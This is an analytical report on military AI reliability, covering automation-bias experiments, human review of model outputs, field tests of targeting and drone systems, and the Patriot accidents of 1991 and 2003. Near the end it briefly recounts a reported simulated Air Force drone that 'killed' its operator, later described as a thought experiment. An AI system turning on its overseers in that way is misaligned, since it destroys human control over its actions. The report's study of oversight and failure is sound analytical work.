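Neither a model's stated confidence nor agreement between copies reliably exposes its errors, so armed forces mostly depend on a person to review its output. Psychologists have studied this arrangement for more than forty years, at first in factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they think people do it badly, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person gets less practice at the task than before but has to do it in the hardest cases. Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies that found even highly motivated people cannot keep a close watch on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

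Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments in 2010. Operators who rely too much on a machine make errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they act on its wrong advice. Both result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Parasuraman and Manzey found this bias in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Operators monitored a machine worst when other tasks competed for their attention.

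### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose a model errs in 5% of cases. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 0.5% of the outputs are still wrong after the review. If the reviewer catches only 30%, 3.5% are still wrong. In general, the remaining error rate is

e × (1 − c)

where e is the model's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches.

| Model's error rate | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 30% |
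|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

If a force replaces a model that errs 5% of the time with one that errs 1% of the time, more errors can still get through if its reviewer relaxes. A reviewer who caught 90% of the first model's errors would miss errors in 0.5% of outputs, while one who caught only 30% of the second model's would miss them in 0.7%. There is evidence that people do relax. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed significantly more bad advice from an aid that was always highly accurate than from one whose accuracy varied.

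Checking less can be reasonable for a reviewer when errors are rare. The two postgraduates who checked citations for *HalluHard* needed about five minutes per claim. At that pace, a careful reviewer would find an error about every 100 minutes if 5% of claims were wrong, but only about every 83 hours if 0.1% were. Few people would stay equally careful through two working weeks without finding an error, and a commander might well assign them other work.

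The formula is also easy to misuse, because c refers to the model's actual errors. Suppose that 80% of images are clear and smoke or trees partly hide the vehicle in the other 20%. The model errs on 1% of the clear images and 21% of the obscured ones, or 5% overall. The reviewer catches 90% of errors in clear images and 30% in obscured ones. If testers planted errors at random among the images, they would find that the reviewer catches 78% of them and would predict a remaining error rate of 1.1%. The true rate is 3.0%, because most of the model's errors are in images that are hard for people too.

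A reviewer's errors also depend on the model's because the reviewer sees its answer. Someone who would have called a vehicle a bus may look again after reading "missile carrier" and decide that the roof looks like a launcher. If the model is wrong on 5% of images and analysts working alone are wrong on 10%, errors would survive review on 0.5% of images (5% × 10%) only if analysts found the model's mistakes no harder than other images and ignored its answers.

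### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft with partly or fully hidden features, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

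People changed their answers 23% of the time. Because the advice was random and there were only two options, it would have disagreed with the first answer about half the time. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed, they gave way in about 46% of disagreements. They had some reason to, since on average they had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing does no worse by taking random advice. We therefore can't tell from the switching rate alone how much harm automation bias did.

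People were more willing to defer in the harder rounds, where they changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often. Those rounds combined tighter time limits with more hidden features, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

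In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could verify the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted chance of switching to it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it.

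These percentages probably understate how often people abandoned a correct answer. They seem to include rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong and the bad advice agreed with it, so there was nothing to switch to. In military use, those rounds would be the most worrying, because the person and the machine would make the same mistake and their agreement would give no one a reason to check again.

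The difference between the groups is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets followed wrong advice in only 20 rounds. The public had answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI's mistakes widely familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice compared with the public's 52%, though the adjustment for practice scores should account for some of that gap. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

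Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from a machine. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of their rounds, and the public did so in 45.1%. The number of rounds suggests that these figures include people who had been right all along. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four-ninths of the rounds included AI advice, so there should be about 524 rounds of AI advice. The analysis includes 516, but only about half of those can have contradicted the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept the answer therefore seems to count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

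### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task with much graver imagined consequences. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them it was fallible.

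| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online participants would have done better by choosing at random, and better still by ignoring the robot. When it agreed, people in both experiments kept their answers about 98% of the time, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. This extra confidence was unjustified because the robot's agreement carried no information.

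Participants used some judgement. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and less likely to change an answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies. In the laboratory, those who changed their answers had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept them. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a humanoid that spoke and gestured, and in 65% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text, so the effect could plausibly occur with ordinary software.

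Holbrook and colleagues never told participants whether their answers had been right, so they had no chance to discover that the robot was guessing. Operators in war often lack this feedback too, but a trained crew should have test results for its system and would usually still have the image in front of it. Holbrook and colleagues say they designed the task to convey grave stakes, not to model real target identification.

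### Soldiers who preferred human advice

Two experiments with people closer to the job, described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), produced a very different result. They tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) evidently describes the same work, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He says participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

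This contradicts Holbrook's results less directly than it seems to, because the Israeli experiments compared two sources of advice, whereas Holbrook's had no human adviser. A soldier can trust software less than an intelligence officer and still follow the software too often. In the nine-country survey, the order of preference depended on how the researchers described the adviser. People deferred most to a human who had undergone extensive testing and training, but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred the algorithm.

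A lower approval rate doesn't show that people are better at spotting errors. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and a wary officer refuses 20% of both the correct and the wrong ones. The officer stops 10 wrong strikes and 190 correct ones. Of the 800 approved strikes, 40 are wrong, which is still 5%. The refusals spare some people, but an approved strike is no more likely to be correct. To measure how well people spot errors, researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong and compare how often people refuse those with how often they refuse the rest.

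People do not necessarily become wary of a machine adviser after working with it for longer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. They then faced a hypothetical dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the same adviser recommended the opposite priority, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers changed them again.

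The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment could not test whether people catch errors. With so few cadets, the true influence of the two advisers could also differ by 20 percentage points. But the second round of changes is troubling for anyone who relies on human review, because many of these cadets had worked with their adviser for months and still shifted their answers one way and then the other as its advice changed.

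### Trials of remedies

Explanations are the most popular remedy. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine advice, and according to the abstract, people evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. This is encouraging if the extra approvals went mainly to correct recommendations, but if they went equally to wrong ones, the explanations only made the software more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs prompt people to verify an output independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A reviewer can check an explanation that points to a particular photograph, but may have nothing to check in one that merely sounds sensible, such as the language model's explanation of its wrong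 answer to the surgeon riddle.

These experiments had no confidence display, but they did tell participants how well tested the adviser was. Across the nine countries, describing an algorithm as extensively tested and trained raised switching by less than 2 percentage points compared with describing it as still in testing. Among the 702 young people with a university background, the description made virtually no difference. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of justified confidence. It would be if the description were true, but in the experiment the "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets gained nothing by believing the label. A confidence display would have the same weakness if the model were badly calibrated.

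Evidence on whether training prevents automation bias is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it does not, but the cadets, who had more training than the public, followed less than half as much bad advice. However, people were not randomly assigned to training, and an academy that selects its students may get people who would have resisted bad advice anyway. The two groups accepted good advice at almost the same rate.

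Another common suggestion is that people should decide before they see the machine's answer. All the participants in the aircraft and missile experiments did this, but Holbrook's participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Deciding first is therefore not enough, at least for a task that people find hard. It may still help, but measuring the benefit would require a comparison group that saw the advice first, and these experiments had none.

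Holbrook and colleagues propose stronger versions, such as a compulsory period of deliberation before the advice appears, or advice that appears only when the operator asks for it. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues, whom they cite, used them to reduce overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. A crew with seconds to identify an aircraft works under very different conditions, so the result may not apply there.

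A second reviewer reduces errors only by catching some that the first misses. If two people each catch 30% of a model's errors independently, they miss 49% between them, and a 5% error rate falls to about 2.5%. If both defer to the machine on the same outputs, the rate is 3.5%, the same as with one reviewer. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which flight crews given wrong cues by an automated aid followed them more often than crews using a paper checklist, and talked less with one another before deciding. The aid seems to have weakened the cross-checking that a second crew member is there to provide.

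### From volunteers to trained crews

Most volunteers in these studies were poor at the tasks, so the results probably overstate how readily a trained crew would defer to AI advice. In the nine-country survey, people who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. A radar operator with years of experience should be less likely to abandon a clear identification than someone who learned three features of an aircraft a few minutes earlier. But expertise offers only limited protection, as the Patriot missile crews involved in the friendly-fire deaths of 2003 were trained operators.

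The advisers' error rates may bias the results in the other direction. The aircraft experiments and Holbrook's all used advice that was wrong about half the time, because participants would see too few rare errors in a short session. If the robot had been wrong in 5% of cases, a participant making 12 decisions would have seen 0.6 errors on average. Seeing 30 errors would take about 600 decisions, and cadets finished the entire West Point survey in a median of 12 minutes. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people check least when a system is consistently accurate, so experiments with an unreliable adviser may underestimate how much a crew would rely on an accurate one. Short experiments also can't reproduce the sixth hour of a quiet watch, when Bainbridge's point about vigilance would matter most.

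Most of these experiments also leave out errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not detect them, because participants could correct an answer only after the adviser had given advice. An analyst who looks only at the vehicles that software flags will not find any that it missed, however sceptical he is about the alerts.

Language models also change the reviewer's task. In the aircraft and missile experiments, the adviser offered one of two labels, so participants knew what they had to judge. A staff officer who reviews a model's summary of intercepted messages has to notice one false sentence among many true ones, or realise that something is missing. The catch rate for aircraft labels is very weak evidence of how often he would catch these errors.

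A force that wants to include human review in a reliability claim therefore has to measure how often its own crews catch the errors its own system actually makes. To estimate a catch rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence, testers need about 138 of these errors. A model that errs in 5% of cases would have to produce nearly 2,800 outputs to yield that many, and testers would have to establish the correct answer for each one.

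## Field tests and exercises with military systems

Armed forces test their systems with their own crews, on test ranges and in large exercises, but seldom publish the results. Most of what outsiders know comes from generals' remarks, leaked test summaries, company blog posts and reporters who watched an exercise. Even accurate accounts can leave out the number of trials, and a success rate means little without that number.

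### Target recognition

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental algorithm that looked for surface-to-surface missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the algorithm first received data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the algorithm was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

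The 90% figure is the algorithm's confidence under the second conditions, not its accuracy under the first, for which Defense One gives no figure. The algorithm was right only 25% of the time there, so its confidence was 65 percentage points too high. An analyst who relied on that confidence for 1,000 identifications would have expected 100 errors and got 750. This is the clearest public case of a military recogniser failing without any sign of error, and the testers caught it only because they knew the right answers.

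The figures are only one officer's spoken recollection. If the test used 20 images and the algorithm got five right, its true accuracy could plausibly lie between 9% and 49%. With 1,000 images and the same score, the range would be 22% to 28%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so nobody can tell from this account which of them lowered the accuracy. The angle is a plausible cause, because the accuracy of Shaya's radar network fell to 26% when the nearest training angle was 45 degrees away. Simpson's own explanation was that the algorithm had been trained on the wrong data. Later retellings have exaggerated the story. Military Times wrote that the algorithm scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test with a second sensor.

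The published figures for Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition project, also come from the press. A week into its first combat trials, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Bloomberg later reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that it did even worse in snow. The two accuracy figures for Maven probably describe different imagery and targets, so the lower one doesn't mean that the system deteriorated. Bloomberg judged that the technology was improving but still had a long way to go, according to The Kyiv Independent's *NYT*, a summary of American reporting on Maven in Ukraine.

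The comparison with analysts is more useful than either figure alone, but it omits false alarms and speed. If analysts have time to examine only a tenth of the images that arrive, they will find 8.4% of the objects, while Maven will find 60% by processing every image. This is a good reason to let Maven search first. But because Maven misses four objects in ten, an area where it finds nothing may not be empty.

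### Battle plans in eight seconds

AI tools also produced some unworkable plans in DASH-2, a 2025 Air Force trial in which they planned how to strike a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. The tools produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while staff using traditional methods produced three in about 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*.

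The tools wrote each plan 400 times as fast as the staff did, but people still have to find the unworkable plans. If checking a plan takes 80 seconds, a quarter of the time the staff took to write one, then checking ten takes over 13 minutes and most of the time saved is lost, although the commander does get more options. To judge the tools properly, the Air Force would also need to know how many of the staff's own plans were unworkable.

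An Air Force official named Cropsey argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can check AI if its uses stay narrow, because they have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. This seems right for gross errors, such as a plan that gives an aircraft a weapon it can't carry, but a plan that depends on a tanker arriving ten minutes earlier than it can would look normal.

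### Boats that stopped and drones that fell

Most of the test failures that have made news since 2025 were obvious. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled automatically, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Keegan reports in *WSJ*, a summary for Sherwood News, that more than a dozen boats shut down.

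It is safer for a boat that can't accept its instructions to stop than to guess, but the motionless boats endangered other vessels in the exercise. In a follow-up report, which the Journal's reporters saw, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril has confirmed that a software fault forced crews to tow several boats, and says it fixed the fault before testing resumed. The sailors and the company disagree about how serious the episode was, but neither blames a learned model.

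Two months later, in another Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat from a different manufacturer hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported, based on videos it had obtained. The videos don't show why the second boat failed to steer clear. The cause could have been a perception error, a fault in ordinary control software or an operator's command.

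In November 2025, an Altius, a winged Anduril drone, fell 8,000 feet to the ground after its release over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and a second one spiralled down in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary for both crashes, so they are better documented than most. Reuters also verified a video of a Ghost X, Anduril's small helicopter drone, spinning out of control during an Army exercise in Germany. Anduril traced that crash to a rotor.

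An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classed the drone crashes as AI incidents because the drones fly autonomously (*Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, 2025). That is a defensible way to catalogue harm, but anyone who uses such a catalogue to estimate how often military AI fails will also be counting hardware failures.

### Heat, ridges and jamming in the Mojave

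Project Convergence Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin in California from 20 to 29 July 2026, was the US Army's largest experiment of its kind. Nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. They fought a regiment that specialises in playing the enemy. The main system tested was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype that combines data for commanders and uses AI in planning and logistics.

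Reporters were present, so this exercise is unusually well described. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) draws on four days of interviews there, and Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) quotes the generals in charge. The Wall Street Journal published its own account in October, which Minval.az, an Azerbaijani news site, summarises. The problems they report fall into two groups:

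| Equipment | Problem | Cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink satellite terminals | Overheated and passed less data | Hardware | Breaking Defense |
| Bolt-M, an Anduril attack drone | Overheated if it stayed in the air too long | Hardware | DefenseScoop |
| Batteries of drones and robots | Struggled in the heat | Hardware | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Servers | Overheated | Hardware | Minval.az |
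| Archer, a small drone flown through goggles | Lost its link over high ridges | Communications | DefenseScoop |
| Drone video | Jamming disrupted it until the drone flew higher | Communications | DefenseScoop |

The heat was expected. Summaries of the Journal's report put the temperature at about 43°C, while Hürriyet cites a British newspaper's figure of 50.5°C. A general had told Breaking Defense (2026) beforehand that it was 106°F (41°C) at the site and that the heat affected anything to do with electronics. At the Army's 2020 exercise in Arizona, temperatures reached 120°F (49°C) and aircraft tyres blew up on the runway, according to C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). Engineers can measure a battery's heat limit before an exercise by testing it in an oven.

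The soldiers got the Starlink antennas working again by draping them with T-shirts soaked in ice water. They could do this because they knew the antennas had overheated and could see at once whether the cooling had helped. A crew whose software mislabels a vehicle doesn't know what went wrong and can't immediately tell whether a fix has worked.

None of the reported problems was a wrong output from a learned model. This is weak evidence that the models worked, because soldiers seem to have used them very little. They flew their drones for limited periods without making full use of the autonomous functions or AI tools, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, another summary of the Journal's report. The soldiers who spoke to DefenseScoop identified targets by watching the video themselves. Anduril said its Bolt-M was connected to NGC2, but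 none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said the drones were on the network. A planning tool could also have produced bad recommendations without any visible sign for a reporter to notice.

Some equipment did well. A hybrid-electric drone with water cooling flew by day and by night, and a Shadow drone kept its link while the opposing force tried to jam it. According to Sky News Arabia, military officials said that data-sharing technology had cut the time for planning missions and briefing troops by two-thirds. Like the eight-second plans of DASH-2, this figure measures speed, and a force would also want to know whether the faster plans were as good as the slower ones.

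The soldiers' experience is also hard to turn into a reliability figure for any one drone. One infantryman had flown the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles. But the troops shared their airspace with other aircraft and chose many short flights over a few long ones, so the short distances are weak evidence of what the drone can do. The Army kept the manufacturers out of the training area to see how soldiers managed without them. A spokesman for Teledyne, which makes another of the drones, complained that his company had very little time to train the operators and couldn't easily separate operator error from malfunction. He called one soldier's report of a 30-second delay "suspect". Troops in war may well have no contractor beside them, but the performance of a crew still learning its equipment is a poor guide to that of a practised one.

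### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Jamming is armies' strongest reason to put learned models on small drones. A pilot who steers by video usually loses the picture in the last moments of an attack, when the drone flies low and close to enemy jammers. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks it and steers the rest of the way. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final strike decision to a human operator. A hit rate for such a drone would therefore mostly measure tracking and steering, not whether software can tell a legitimate target from a civilian one.

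According to Chomsky, Anduril says that electronic warfare early in the war left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10% to 15%. This manufacturer's estimate describes the problem that terminal guidance is supposed to solve, but it is given without the number of flights it is based on. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss the performance of Anduril's equipment with Reuters, citing secrecy laws that restrict information on how well weapons work. The same laws restrict official measurements of guided drones, so the public largely depends on figures that manufacturers and officials choose to release.

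Any report of a hit rate should state its denominator. If a unit launches 100 guided drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 45 hit it, the hit rate is 75% per marked target and 45% per launch. Only the per-launch rate can fairly be compared with a rate for manually flown drones that also counts every launch. The hit rate also depends on the choice of targets, because software that can track a lone truck on a road may lose it among parked cars.

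If jamming has cut the link to the drone, the pilot can't see when this software fails, for example when the tracker switches from a tank to a nearby tractor. A second drone might record the strike, but a unit that has lost its link to one drone won't always have another overhead.

### The developers' reply

Anduril partly agreed with the reports of late 2025: "We do fail … a lot." It says that more than 200 engineers at six sites carry out thousands of tests a year, and that the press picked out a handful of setbacks. Madeline Hart, who has written a book with the technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, argues in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build* that an explosion on the test range is better than one on the battlefield. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, published in War on the Rocks, discusses a 2023 story about a simulated Air Force drone that "killed"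 its operator. The story turned out to describe a thought experiment, but the article argues that a real test with that result would have done its job by exposing the problem. It adds that if every such disclosure brings calls to stop development, there will be fewer disclosures.

This is a sound defence of testing. A developer who never sees a failure is probably not testing hard enough, and public embarrassment gives people a reason to stage easier trials. But it is a much weaker argument that a product has become reliable, because that depends on how the product performs after it is repaired. In one Altius trial, Anduril found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously, fixed it, and flew the drone successfully two days later. If the fault affected one launch in ten, an unrepaired drone would also have had a 90% chance of flying that day. Showing with 95% confidence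 that at least 90% of launches succeed would take 29 successes in a row, which Anduril may have run among its thousands of tests.

Anduril's other figures also omit the number of failures. The company says that one Army brigade flew the Ghost X on nearly 400 sorties. If none had failed, that would support a reliability of about 0.993 per sortie, but in its published reply Anduril praises the drone's reliability without saying how many did. Its spokeswoman told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no details of the results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed.

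The reply is also more convincing for a prototype than for a product already on sale. Anduril had described Altius as battle-ready and had sent hundreds to Ukraine before the two crashes in Florida. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of the drones worth up to $50 million. A failure at that stage may still help the engineers, but it also matters to customers who already have the drone. The sailors in the Navy test wrote that the company's representatives had misguided them and that safety violations were continuing, rather than complaining that a test had produced a failure.

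Anduril's argument is weaker for learned models, which can fail without anyone noticing, even in a test. The company also cites the view that an "85 percent solution" that soldiers have today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. A commander can launch more drones to make up for 15% that crash, but launching more makes things worse if 15% attack the wrong vehicle.

### What gets released

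A single successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. After Project Convergence, the Army announced in *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* (EIN Presswire) that a munition launched from a manned aircraft had "independently identified and terminated a high-priority threat". One success in one trial shows, with 95% confidence, only that the munition's reliability is at least 0.05. It may be far higher, and the Army, which plans to field the weapon in fiscal year 2027, presumably has more data.

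Companies and armed forces tend to publicise their successes, and journalists look for failures, so counts of publicly reported successes or failures are almost useless for estimating the failure rate. Independent evaluators have less reason to report selectively. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports on major programmes every year, though with a much smaller staff since cuts in 2025. Large purchases depend on trial results. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that, after a competition in September 2026, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers. If 1% of those drones have a defect that the competition was too short to expose, the forces will receive 600 defective drones.

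The Army's evaluators at Project Convergence focused on NGC2 and combined soldiers' comments with digital logs from the system. In August they told DefenseScoop that they were still working on the results and had nothing to share. The logs could be more useful than any of the anecdotes because the organisers at a training centre, unlike in war, can find out afterwards where every opposing vehicle was. They could then compare the software's reports with what was there and count the errors that nobody noticed at the time.

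## Accidents, close calls and reported performance in war

Armies at war have no list of where every enemy vehicle was, so they usually learn of a wrong output from its consequences. For example, a missile lands on a barracks, a friendly aircraft fails to return, or an officer asks at the last moment where a report came from. Enough detail is public about three cases to trace each one from the error to its discovery. Two, from 1991 and 2003, involve Patriot, an American air defence system that launches missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Patriot was rule-based, meaning that programmers wrote its rules and it learned nothing from data. The third, from 2026, involves a chatbot.

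The Patriot cases are still relevant to AI because in both, a system that was running normally gave a wrong output in conditions it handled badly, and little on the screen warned the crew. Engineers could later trace Patriot's errors to particular rules and calculations, but they often can't do this with a trained model, which makes the same kind of failure harder to explain and repair.

### A clock error at Dhahran, 1991

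On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, had been running for more than 100 hours and did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to a software error that made the system's tracking less accurate the longer it ran.

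Patriot's radar first scanned its whole beam. When it picked up an object that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The system then processed echoes only from a window, called the range gate, around that position. It confirmed the object as a Scud and kept tracking it if it appeared in the window, but lost the missile if the window was in the wrong place.

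The computer counted the time since it was switched on in tenths of a second. To convert this count to seconds it had to multiply by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the remaining digits. GAO's figures imply that it lost about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick, which is the error that results from cutting off the binary form of 0.1 after 23 places. With 36,000 ticks in an hour,

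clock error = 0.0000000954 × 36,000 × hours of running

After 100 hours, the error was 0.343 seconds. Multiplying the error by the missile's speed gives the distance by which the window was misplaced:

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
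| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

GAO's distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the final shift 575 metres instead of 687. The discrepancy doesn't affect the explanation, because the last column doesn't depend on the speed. It is extrapolated from a 20% shift after eight hours in data from Israeli Patriot units. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, so Alpha Battery had probably been unable to track Scuds for about 80 hours when the missile arrived.

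There is little evidence about what the crew saw. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that no Patriots were fired and that the attack also wounded 97 people. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), a post to an internet discussion group, paraphrased an Aviation Week article as saying that the system did not display the Scud. The article blamed the missile's unusual speed, but GAO later found a different cause, so the article's other details need some caution. Still, a failure to display the Scud would fit GAO's explanation. The crew would then have seen the same display as on a night with no missile, and would have learned of the failure only when the Scud landed.

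The Army had the information it needed two weeks before the attack. The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data on 11 February and released a corrected version on 16 February. On 21 February, it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not specify how long. Officials assumed that no one ran a battery for long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

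A simple calculation would have been enough to prevent the failure. The window shifted by 20% in eight hours, so it would shift by 50% in 20 hours. Officials never used the Israeli data to work out how long the system could run before it failed. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have kept the battery working until the new software arrived.

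The American units had not found the error themselves partly because they kept no detailed record of the system's performance. Patriot had no built-in data recorder. The Israelis used portable recorders, but American commanders declined to, fearing that these might shut the system down unexpectedly. Their choice was understandable, since a shutdown during an attack could be fatal. However, crews would have noticed a shutdown, and the lack of recordings made it harder to find errors that gave no obvious sign.

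Ordinary testing could easily have missed the error too. Patriot's designers expected it to face aircraft and cruise missiles and to spend only a few hours in one place. Testers could have run ten batteries for ten hours each and logged 100 hours without this failure, because the risk depended on how long each battery had been running. The resulting reliability figure would have been valid for a ten-hour watch but not for a four-day one. The Army carried out an endurance test only after the war. The White House's 2026 definition of reliability leaves out the time interval, which mattered most at Dhahran.

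### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot, which had missed a real threat at Dhahran, reported threats that did not exist during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software's part in military accidents, describes three incidents. On 23 March, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado bomber and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile without causing casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

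The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the criteria for this class were very broad. The Patriot crew therefore saw what appeared to be an incoming missile and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They could have waited for more information, but waiting might have killed them if the classification had been right. The display did not show that it was wrong, and they learned of the mistake only after the aircraft was lost.

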